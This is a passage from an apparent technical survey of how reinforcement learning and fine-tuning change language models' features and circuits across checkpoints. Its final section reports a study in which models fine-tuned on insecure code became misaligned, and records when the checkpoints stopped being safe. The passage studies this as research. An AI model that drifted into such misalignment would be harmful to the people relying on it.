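Du and colleagues tested whether the strengthened features affect behaviour by adding the features' directions to layer 27 of the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. They measured strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer in the wrapper; lenient accuracy, which ignores the format; and the tag rate, which is the share of answers with a wrapper, right or wrong.

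| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base with steering, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering did about as well as training, and both mostly changed the output format. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate. If training had raised only the tag rate, to 0.533, and left lenient accuracy at 0.275, strict accuracy would have reached about 0.275 × 0.533 = 0.147, most of the way to the 0.175 it reached with training. Steering along random directions did not produce the same peak.

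By these scores, steering raised strict accuracy by 0.142 and training raised it by 0.125, so steering recovered 114% of the training gain. The paper's abstract gives around 80%. That figure may come from dividing 0.142 by the trained model's score of 0.175 (81%) instead of by its gain.

Neither percentage is precise. The reported confidence intervals correspond to a sample of 120 problems. Under strict scoring, the base model got 6 right, the steered model 23 and the trained model 21. The steered result is also the best of four steering strengths tried on the same problems. At α = 5 strict accuracy was 0.075, and at α = 20 the model got nothing right.

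The choice of score mattered as much as the strength of the steering. Du and colleagues had earlier used only lenient accuracy and very strong steering, and concluded that steering was useless or harmful. A steering test needs a score that measures the behaviour the features are thought to control.

### What the intermediate checkpoints added

Two checkpoints would have been enough for almost all of these results. Drift is calculated from only the first and last checkpoints, and the steering test compares the base model with the final one. The features could have come from a dictionary trained on just those two models.

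Seeing the order of events required intermediate checkpoints. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in formatting features. A high early learning rate doesn't fully explain this, because if the cosine learning rate schedule covered all 600 steps, the first 50 account for only about 17% of the summed learning rate.

Du and colleagues describe the drift as gradual, but the 86% falls within the first of 12 intervals. There is no checkpoint between steps 0 and 50, so the change could have taken five steps or all fifty. This run is a good reason to add a few checkpoints to the first interval of an evenly spaced schedule.

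The evidence that reasoning improved after formatting is weaker. Du and colleagues report that features for reasoning content changed after the formatting features, but give no comparable percentage. After the original schedule had slowed learning almost to a stop, they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model in that test, and the tag rate reached 0.983. If the test again had 120 problems, the trained model gave only 13 more correct answers than the base model, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

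A second method used the checkpoints to select features whose average strength closely followed the reward during training. It again selected mostly features for paragraph breaks, line breaks and section markers, with correlations of up to 0.93. Any two quantities that rise steadily over 13 checkpoints will correlate strongly, so these correlations don't show that the reward caused each feature to grow.

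Both ways of choosing features favour those that move in one direction. A feature that rises and then returns to its starting value has a drift of zero and may correlate poorly with reward. The largest departure from the start,

max over t of |ā(t) − ā(0)|

would catch it. For the feature in the opening example, drift is 0.05 but the largest departure is 0.30.

### What the readings could miss

The last prompt token may be the wrong place to look for changes in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared Qwen3 4B before and after GRPO on 120 competition problems. The base model wrote the answers, but the researchers substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also tested the reverse. Replacing a similarly small share of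 the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices gradually lowered its accuracy to the base model's level. If the gain depends on a few decisions in the middle of an answer, a reading taken before the answer begins may not show it.

The dictionary also left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start of the run and 54% at the end. The small increase suggests the dictionary fitted all the checkpoints about equally well, but the unexplained half could contain important changes, including rare new features.

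Reinforcement learning appears to have changed more than formatting. Du and colleagues also identified a set of features linked to arithmetic. Setting these to zero in the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, whereas removing a set of formatting features changed it by no more than 0.008. Yet forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model added at most 0.06 to accuracy, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active as the answer went on in the trained model but faded in the base model. Steering by a fixed amount can make a model use a wrapper, but arithmetic probably needs activity that changes with each step of the calculation.

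Du and colleagues conclude that short reinforcement learning runs mainly bring out abilities the model already has. In one test, they took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B got wrong before the training and right afterwards. Even without the training, the model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts.

Results with worked examples in the prompt support this conclusion more strongly for easy problems than for hard ones. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 it reached after training. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 0.360 to 0.452, about a third of the way to the 0.614 it reached after training.

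All of these models are small. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but removing features to test causes gave inconclusive results at those sizes.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates features

A second study with closely spaced checkpoints reached a different conclusion. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B through 29 checkpoints, from step 2 to step 58. It reports 13 features that start near zero and rise, and argues that training built them from scratch.

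The measurements don't establish that. The score compares a feature's share of all activation on reasoning words with its share on other words. A feature that scores zero doesn't favour reasoning words, but it may still be active. The researchers also trained their dictionary only on the final checkpoint, so an old feature that rotated into its final direction would look new. One of the 13 features fires on the phrase that introduces the final answer, which fits the formatting changes Du and colleagues found.

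More new-looking features didn't mean better learning, either. The researchers trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems, where hard meant the base model had failed all eight attempts. Training on the hard problems produced 35 rising features that the other two runs lacked, compared with 5 for easy and 4 for medium, but improved accuracy least.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained one copy of each base model with GRPO and another on a stronger model's written solutions, using the same 47,000 maths problems for both. Using crosscoders at the middle layer, they found many features specific to the supervised models but few specific to the GRPO models.

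They also saved five checkpoints per run, trained a separate crosscoder to compare each with the base model, and listed the 50 features most specific to each checkpoint. The lists soon stabilized in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning, lists from consecutive checkpoints shared almost no features until near the end of the run.

This continual turnover and the early burst that Du and colleagues found could both be real, though they seem to conflict. With batches of 128 problems, Shi and colleagues' checkpoints were about 73 steps apart, so a burst in the first 50 steps would have ended before the first checkpoint. The ranking of features can also keep changing after most of the total change has happened.

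Some of the turnover may be noise. Few features stood out in the GRPO models, so many of the top 50 probably had similar scores, and small errors would reorder them. Shi and colleagues also don't explain how they matched features across the five separately trained crosscoders. The two-seed control for matched dictionaries would show how much the lists differ by chance.

Their causal tests have a similar weakness. They selected questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were stronger in the trained model. Setting those features to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, and amplifying them let the base models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. But the base models started at zero on these questions, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only raise their scores. Random guessing would score 20% to 25%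 on questions with four or five options, and four of the ten gains were below 25%. The larger gains are better evidence, but the tests lacked a control with random features.

### Distillation and tool use

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a method that resembles reinforcement learning because the model being trained (the student) writes its own answers. A teacher model then scores every token. They analysed only the final checkpoint of each run, using crosscoders trained on the teacher and on the student before and after training.

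They found no new features in the student. In all three of their main settings, more than 98% of frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. With one teacher, the student's accuracy on competition maths still rose from 41.6% to 56.6%, so small changes in how often features fire can accompany a large change in behaviour. The features that changed most included some for words at which the model selects its next step. A feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often after distillation, and 34% less often in the teacher than in the original student.

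That teacher was a version of the student that had been trained with reinforcement learning. None of the crosscoder's features belonged mainly to the teacher, which agrees with Shi and colleagues, who found few new features after reinforcement learning.

The two groups disagree about supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues found no new features after a short round of it on the teacher's answers. They attribute the difference to the data, since Shi and colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model. But the training and the crosscoders also differed. Yu and colleagues trained with LoRA on 704 examples, whereas Shi and colleagues trained all the weights on a far larger set. Shi and colleagues' crosscoder used the length penalty that can make shared features look new, and Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK. Running a BatchTopK crosscoder on Shi and colleagues' models would show how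 much the penalty matters.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5 3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Strengthening one feature in the trained model raised the share of responses that named a valid tool by 65 percentage points. This result came from the best of many settings, tested on 40 prompts, and the researchers did not retest that setting on new prompts.

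The feature responds to the markers around a tool call, so this result is also about format. The crosscoder reserved some features for each model in advance, so the feature is "exclusive" to the trained model by design. An ordinary crosscoder produced a similar gain of 70 points, but with 33 features. The researchers say they did not test how well the base model could use tools with a better prompt, so the experiment can't show that training created the ability.

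| Study | Intermediate checkpoints | Result on new features |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Yes, every 50 steps | Mostly stronger formatting features |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Yes, 29 in 58 steps | 13 features reported as new |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes, five per run | Few from reinforcement learning, many from supervised fine-tuning |
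| Yu and colleagues | No | None from distillation |
| Shportko and colleagues | No | Exclusive features, but by design |

Although Yu and colleagues used only endpoints, they developed a technique that could produce trajectories. A crosscoder's shared strengths can't show which model made a feature fire. Their "swap readout" puts the activation h of a single student checkpoint into both student inputs and leaves the teacher's input unchanged:

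a = (W_before + W_after) h + W_teacher h_teacher + b

A feature fires when its entry in *a* passes a threshold. If *h* comes from a different checkpoint but the text stays the same, the teacher's part doesn't change, so any difference comes from the student. Filling only one student input would be unreliable because the student's activations before and after training differ by just 7% to 12%. With so small a difference, the crosscoder learns the sum of the two matrices well but leaves much of their difference at its random starting values.

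The readout also works on checkpoints that the crosscoder never saw in training. On one such checkpoint it explained 0.756 of the variance, compared with 0.755 for the base student. One crosscoder trained on the endpoints could therefore be used to track firing rates through the whole run, although it would miss any feature that exists only in the middle.

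## Following a circuit from checkpoint to checkpoint

Fine-tuning can leave a model's features in place and still change how the model uses them. Following a circuit from checkpoint to checkpoint can show whether the model still solves a task with the same components and connections.

### How to extract a circuit

The usual method treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately), and the output. Each node adds its result to a running total that later nodes read, so it has an edge to every node in later layers.

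Researchers use pairs of inputs to find the edges that matter for a task. A clean input brings out the behaviour, and a corrupted input has the same form but calls for a different answer. In indirect object identification, a standard task, the text mentions John and Mary and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the answer should be "John".

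The direct test of an edge is to run the clean input, replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted input, and measure how much the output changes. Even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, so researchers usually estimate all the effects together from gradients. A common estimate is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

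score(e) = |(a_corr − a_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ gₖ|

Here a_clean and a_corr are the activations that edge e carries for the two inputs. Each gₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the edge's activation, taken at one of m points on a straight line between the inputs.

Averaging gradients at several points helps when an effect levels off. Suppose the output rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, replacing it changes the output by 1. The gradient is 0 at the clean input, which gives a score of 0, and 1 at the corrupted input, which gives a score of 2. Averaging the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 gives a score of 0.8, which is much closer to the true change of 1.

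The researcher averages the scores over many input pairs, keeps the highest-scoring edges and drops any that no longer connect to the rest. The cut-off can be a fixed share, such as the top 5% of edges, or the smallest set that is faithful enough to the full model. To test faithfulness, the researcher runs the clean input while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. If F(M) is the performance of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit,

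faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%

A circuit that scores 0.68 when the full model scores 0.80 is 85% faithful.

### Measuring turnover

The overlap measure that Du and colleagues applied to lists of features is called the Jaccard index. For two circuits A and B, it is

J(A, B) = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

If both circuits have the same number of edges and training has replaced a fraction r of them, their Jaccard index is J = (1 − r) / (1 + r). Replacing 10% of the edges lowers the index to 0.82, and replacing half lowers it to 0.33. Two random selections of 5% of a model's edges share about 5% of their members, for an index of about 0.026. Real circuits usually overlap far more than that, so an index above 0.026 is weak evidence that a circuit has persisted.

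The change rate averages the turnover between successive checkpoints:

change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (changesₜ / S₀) × 100%

The sum runs over the n intervals between checkpoints, changesₜ is the number of edges that change status in an interval, and S₀ is the number of edges in the first circuit. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges, and 200, 100, 60 and 40 edges change status in the next four intervals, the rate is 10%. Researchers can calculate the same rate for nodes.

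The change rate, like path length, depends on checkpoint spacing, and an edge that leaves the circuit and later returns counts twice. The Jaccard index between the first and last circuits gives the net change.

### Circuits during arithmetic fine-tuning

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, applied these measures to tasks that the model did badly before fine-tuning. They trained Pythia 1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of maths problems, and extracted circuits containing 5% of the edges from the original model and from ten later checkpoints. They kept a fifth of the problems out of training and used those to find the circuits and measure accuracy. These are their results for LoRA with rank 32:

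| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

Most nodes stayed in the circuits, but the edges changed more. In the three tasks that Wang and colleagues highlight, the edge change rate was two to three times the node change rate. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, edges were added and removed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Each interval brought fewer changes as training went on. Full fine-tuning gave the same pattern, as did LoRA on two larger models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B.

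Part of the gap between edges and nodes comes from how they are counted, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. Pythia 1.4B has about 410 nodes and at least 80,000 edges, so the average node in a 5% circuit has about 20 or more edges. Most of those can change without removing the node from the circuit.

The shrinking changes don't necessarily mean the circuit was settling into a final form, either. Most learning-rate schedules make the weights move less late in a run, which would reduce turnover anyway.

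A second experiment gives some evidence that the edge changes are meaningful. Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers with the most edge changes, then compared this with five random layers. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on number sequences was 92.2% with the chosen layers and 81.7% with random ones. The gap was much smaller on multiplication and division, at 96.0% against 95.5%. The choice of layers may not explain the whole gain on number sequences. The chosen layers also had twice the learning rate of the others in that task, and the paper lists no rates for the random version.

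### Tasks the model already knew

Earlier studies had found less reorganisation. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with two papers from 2024 in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits and added a few components. Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, which means following what the text says about several objects, and Chhabra and colleagues studied indirect object identification.

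The choice of tasks could explain the difference. GPT-2 gets about 98% of indirect object problems right before fine-tuning, so a new circuit could improve its accuracy only slightly. A model that gets only 18% of additions and subtractions right may have no good circuit to strengthen. Wang and colleagues add that some of the earlier work fine-tuned on general data instead of data for the task.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because Wang and colleagues didn't apply their method to a task the model already did well. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier conclusion was about components, and the components in the arithmetic circuits were fairly stable too. A direct test would be to fine-tune one model on a familiar task and an unfamiliar one, and extract both circuits by the same method.

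### How much turnover is noise

A hard cut-off can make a small measurement error look like a change in the circuit. An edge that barely makes the top 5% can drop out and be replaced if its score falls slightly. Suppose a researcher measures every edge twice in the same model, the scores follow a normal distribution, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. The two top 5% lists share only about 64% of their edges, a Jaccard index of 0.47. Real scores often include a few very large values, which makes the strongest edges more stable than in this example, but weaker edges can still move in and out of the top 5%.

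Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability by extracting circuits repeatedly from the same model. They studied GPT-2 Small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks:

| What changed between extractions | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from one dataset with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.561 |
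| New datasets | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

If two circuits are the same size, a Jaccard index of 0.561 means that about 28% of each circuit's edges are absent from the other. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index across at least 100 bootstrap resamples is 0.8 or higher.

The instability arises partly because an edge's effect depends on the input. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With a simpler gradient estimate that uses only one point, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

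To tell whether training changed a circuit, we need a baseline for how much the extracted circuit varies at a single checkpoint. Suppose the circuits extracted at neighbouring checkpoints overlap by 0.60. If circuits extracted from two samples of inputs at the same checkpoint overlap by 0.58, the difference between checkpoints is no evidence that training changed the circuit. If they overlap by 0.90, training probably did change it.

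This baseline can be too strict when every checkpoint gets the same inputs, because the checkpoints then share much of their sampling error. A more sensitive test is to split the inputs in half and extract circuits from both checkpoints with each half. Edges that are new in the later checkpoint with both halves are much less likely to be noise.

Wang and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model, after altering 10% to 90% of the problems, for example by changing a number. The circuits of the pretrained and fine-tuned models changed less than those of a randomly initialised one. But the researchers didn't compare this variation with the turnover between checkpoints, so their results don't show how much of the turnover was noise. Turnover declined over the run, which suggests that some of the early turnover was real, since constant noise would cause about the same number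 of changes in every interval. However, the noise could also have declined if the scores became easier to tell apart as the model learned the task.

Overlap can also be misleadingly high. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict steps in short proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They grouped each circuit's edges by layer and type and compared the ten highest-scoring groups. Repeated extraction from the same checkpoint gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but in a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

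Tied scores caused a larger error in another of their comparisons. The top ten attention heads had an overlap of 0.666 between a model with all its weights and one with 75% of them set to zero. Many heads had equal scores, and the selection rule took tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. Choosing at random among the tied heads lowered the overlap to 0.028. Sheng and Fu therefore recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with the cut-off.

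### Faithfulness to a model that is wrong

On most of the arithmetic tasks, the circuits were more than 80% faithful at every checkpoint, including the one before fine-tuning, when the model got most of the problems wrong. A faithful circuit for such a model reproduces its errors, and may do little more than recognise a calculation and produce a plausible number. Replacing that circuit with one that can add is a different kind of change from rewiring a circuit that could already add. For the same reason, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* warns that circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful.

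Some versions of the faithfulness score also become unstable when the model can barely do the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the ratio

faithfulness = Q_circuit / Q_model

where Q is how much the output changes between the corrupted and the clean input. Suppose Q is 0.02 for the model and 0.05 for the circuit. The ratio is 2.5, which looks terrible, although the difference is only 0.03. Later in training, when Q for the model is 0.80, the same difference gives a ratio of 1.04. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on individual inputs often arise in this way and not from a bad circuit. Plotting both Q values at every checkpoint avoids the confusion.

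One remedy for both problems is to extract circuits only from examples that every checkpoint answers correctly. For addition and subtraction up to 300, this would leave at most about 180 of the 1,000 held-out problems. A checkpoint could have guessed some of these correctly, and the rest are probably easier than average.

### Method, wording and task

The extraction method can affect a circuit more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. The circuits were sets of attention heads and MLP blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

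Settings within one method matter too. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on a year-comparison task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and one circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with their median circuit. These circuits had just 10 to 33 edges, so a few differences could lower the overlap a lot. The method and all its settings have to stay the same throughout a run.

Wording can also determine which circuit the method finds. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 Small matches verbs to their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost nothing with those from the other. Changes in a circuit across checkpoints may therefore apply only to the templates in the test set. Wu and colleagues also propose a version of EAP-IG that weights each gradient by how far the activation moves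 near the point where the gradient is taken. When the data was resampled, this version's circuits were about as stable as those from EAP-IG, or more so.

A circuit found for one task may also not be very specific to that task. Across five models and six tasks, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The gap was 29.4 points when they built circuits from individual neurons, but those circuits varied far more between examples. Neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks.

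If a circuit of heads and blocks changes during fine-tuning, the change may be in parts of the model that many tasks use. Extracting a circuit for an unrelated task at the same checkpoints is a useful control. Edges may be more specific to a task than whole components, but they also overlap between tasks. Wang and colleagues found that 357 of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges for addition and subtraction were also in the top 1,000 for multiplication and division.

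Removing the new parts of a circuit is a better test of whether they matter. Sheng and Fu ran a similar test on a model trained with reinforcement learning on proofs that combine several rules. They removed the components that were in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for individual rules. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

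A researcher could remove the edges that have joined the circuit since step 0 of fine-tuning and check whether accuracy falls back towards its starting level. Removing the same number of random edges from the same layers would show how much accuracy falls from damage alone.

### When the components change but the algorithm stays the same

Other components can take over a task during training without changing how the model solves it. The clearest evidence comes from pretraining, where *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked a head in Pythia 160M that copies the correct name in indirect object problems. The head took on this role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still did the task well.

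The researchers first worked out the circuit's algorithm at the end of training. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and the last group copies the remaining name into the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step at earlier checkpoints. These shares were generally above 50% once the circuit had formed, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, but it may not hold for harder tasks, which a model could solve in more than one way.

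This gives researchers who track fine-tuning a reason to score what each head does, as well as whether it is in the circuit. If many edges change but the roles stay the same, that would suggest the computation has moved to other components. But someone has to work out the algorithm first, which takes much longer than extracting a list of edges.

Attention heads also changed roles often in a larger model. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed factual recall through 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 7B and compared them with the final model. They traced each answer back through the components that contributed most to it, a different method from EAP-IG. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed only to particular facts changed most. Their overlap between the last of the 40 checkpoints and the final model was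 0.2, though the two were about 1.9 trillion training tokens apart. The MLP blocks were more stable.

Li and Subramani studied ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the last two from a short final stage on curated data. They measured how much of each example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and between 0% and 26% for most of the remaining run. The model was near chance on most of the tasks early on, so the early consistency doesn't mean it had a good method for solving them.

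The final stage of pretraining resembles fine-tuning more than the rest does, because it is short and uses selected data. It raised accuracy on a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects from 38% to 98%, and on addition from 2% to 37%. Before this stage, removing the circuit for indirect object identification lowered accuracy on that task more than removing random components did, by 50% to 70% of the model's original accuracy. Afterwards, the difference was only 9% to 13%. The model may have spread the task over more components, but the difference would also shrink if removing random components had become more harmful. Plotting accuracy separately for each kind of removal would help distinguish these explanations.

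## Testing whether a sudden jump is a phase change

When a behaviour goes from rare to common between two checkpoints, a plot of the behaviour can't show which of three things happened. Components inside the model may have reorganised within a few steps, which is a phase change. The model may have changed steadily, while the score rose only once the change passed some threshold. Or the model may have changed at any speed during an interval when nobody saved a checkpoint, such as the first 50 steps of Du and colleagues' reinforcement learning run.

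### A steady change that looks sudden

Researchers usually report a behaviour as a rate p, the share of sampled answers that show it. What the model computes is closer to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If a model is choosing between two tokens, the log-odds are simply the difference between their logits. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 0.2 per step for 40 steps:

| Step | Log-odds | Rate |
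|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 10 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 20 | −2 | 12% |
| 30 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | +2 | 88% |

The rate of harmful answers stays below 2% until about step 10, then climbs from 27% to 73% between steps 25 and 35, although nothing inside the model has sped up. Small samples make the rise look more sudden. At step 5 the true rate is 0.7%, so a sample of 100 answers has about an even chance of containing no harmful ones. If a researcher records only the model's most probable answer, the score jumps from 0 to 100% at step 30.

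Requiring a change to exceed a minimum size can hide its early part in the same way. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change above a threshold that depends on the metric and the application, and uses 10 percentage points in an example. With that threshold, the first 15 steps of the run above contain no shift, because the rate rises only from 0.2% to 4.7%. Over the same steps, however, the log-odds make three-eighths of their total change.

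### Plotting a continuous measure

The first check is to plot a continuous measure beside the behaviour. A researcher can take a fixed harmful answer and a fixed harmless one, add up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens at every checkpoint, and plot the difference between the two totals. If the difference changes steadily while the behaviour jumps, the jump probably comes from how the behaviour is scored.

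The continuous measure has to determine the behaviour. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) fine-tuned small models on ten sentences whose correct last word had a near-synonym, as "longing" has "yearning", and measured the models after every step. In SmolLM 360M, the probability of "longing" rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in one step, while their measure of the gap between the two words' logits grew by only 0.009. They concluded that the model had changed smoothly and that the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, had produced the jump.

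Their numbers don't support this. A rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.95 is a jump of 2.9 in log-odds, which the softmax can't produce from a change of 0.009 in the logits. The gap they plotted used word vectors rescaled to length 1 and compared only two words, so it must have missed whatever jumped.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's results on training settings are more useful. They measured how concentrated a change was by dividing the largest single-step change by the average one. Over 50 steps, this ratio is 1 if growth is steady and 50 if it all happens in one step. It was 33.7 for "longing" and 4.3 for "purpose", but "purpose" also jumped when they raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00003. In SmolLM 360M, nine of the ten sentences had a ratio above 5 with full fine-tuning, and none did with LoRA at the same learning rate. In Llama 3.2 1B, all ten jumped with both methods, which they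 could not explain.

A jump may reflect how fast the weights were moving. Plotting the measure against both the step number and the summed learning rate helps separate a change in the model from a change in training speed.

### Finer checkpoints and more seeds

If the continuous measure jumps too, the next check is to rerun the interval from a checkpoint saved with its optimizer state, saving every step or two. Several checkpoints should fall inside the rise, because otherwise the plot can show only that the change took less time than the gap between checkpoints. Reporting how many steps the rise took is more informative than calling it sudden.

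A jump in a single run may come from one unusual batch of data, so the run needs repeating with other random seeds. Pretraining can be very repeatable. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 checkpoints. They trained models of three architectures with six seeds each, and from step 80 onwards the models' word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 at any step. Fine-tuning runs can differ much more in their timing. If one run jumps at step 12 and another at step 24, their average rises in two smaller steps. Averaging many runs with different timings makes the rise look gradual, so each run should have its own curve on the plot.

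### Change-point tests

A change-point test replaces judgment by eye with a calculation. Manna and colleagues ran two of them on how strongly their small model preferred grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones during pretraining. They used the continuous gap in log-perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, because accuracy can mask small or noisy differences. One test, a form of CUSUM (cumulative sum), computes for each checkpoint t

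CUSUM(t) = |average reading after t − average reading up to t|

and picks the t with the largest value. The other comes from a software library called ruptures and splits the series where the distribution of readings changes most. The two often disagreed. For one type of question, CUSUM picked step 350 and ruptures step 9,750. For a set of sentences about causative verbs, they picked steps 30,000 and 8,200.

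This form of CUSUM always returns a change point, even if the readings rise by the same amount at every checkpoint, and this may explain some of these results. With such a steady rise, the difference between the averages before and after the split is the same wherever the series is split, so the checkpoint the test picks depends on noise. It will often be near one end of the run, where one of the averages is based on only a few readings.

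A better test asks whether a jump explains the log-odds better than a steady trend does. It compares

y = a + bt

with

y = a + bt + c · (1 if t > τ, otherwise 0)

where τ is the step of the jump and c its size. The researcher finds the τ that fits best, then simulates many series from the straight line with the same amount of noise and repeats the search on each. If a jump as large as the real one rarely appears in the simulations, a steady trend is an unlikely explanation. An ordinary p-value for c would be too small, because the researcher chose τ to make the jump look as large as possible. A smooth curve can also beat a straight line without any jump, so it is worth repeating the test with a curved trend.

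### Intervening before and after the jump

Even a clear jump in a continuous measure can come from gradual changes in many components. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads. The heads' combined contributions produced a sharp change in the model's performance, so finding when that change happened did not identify the heads responsible.

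A researcher who suspects that a particular head or feature is behind the jump can disable it at one checkpoint before the jump and at one after. If the component reorganised during the jump, disabling it should affect the behaviour only a little at the earlier checkpoint and a lot at the later one. As a reverse test, the researcher can copy the component's activity from the later checkpoint into the earlier one to see whether the behaviour appears there.

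Copying a component between checkpoints works less well when the rest of the model has changed too. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) patched layers between fine-tuning checkpoints of speech recognition models whose performance had collapsed in the first ten updates. The checkpoints were less compatible at higher learning rates, and at the highest rate, patching no region of layers restored recognition. A failed copy doesn't show that a component was irrelevant, because the component may depend on changes in the layers around it.

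### Emergent misalignment across checkpoints

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran the largest checkpoint study of a worrying change during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code, and trained a control copy of each model on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a run as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the control.

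GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original research on the problem. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B did so with both random seeds, and three more did with one seed. For these seven runs, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was still "safe", and measured how much of the final skill at writing insecure code it had by then:

| Model and seed | Task learned | Last safe step (of 40) |
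|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B, seed 200 | 75.1% | 12 |
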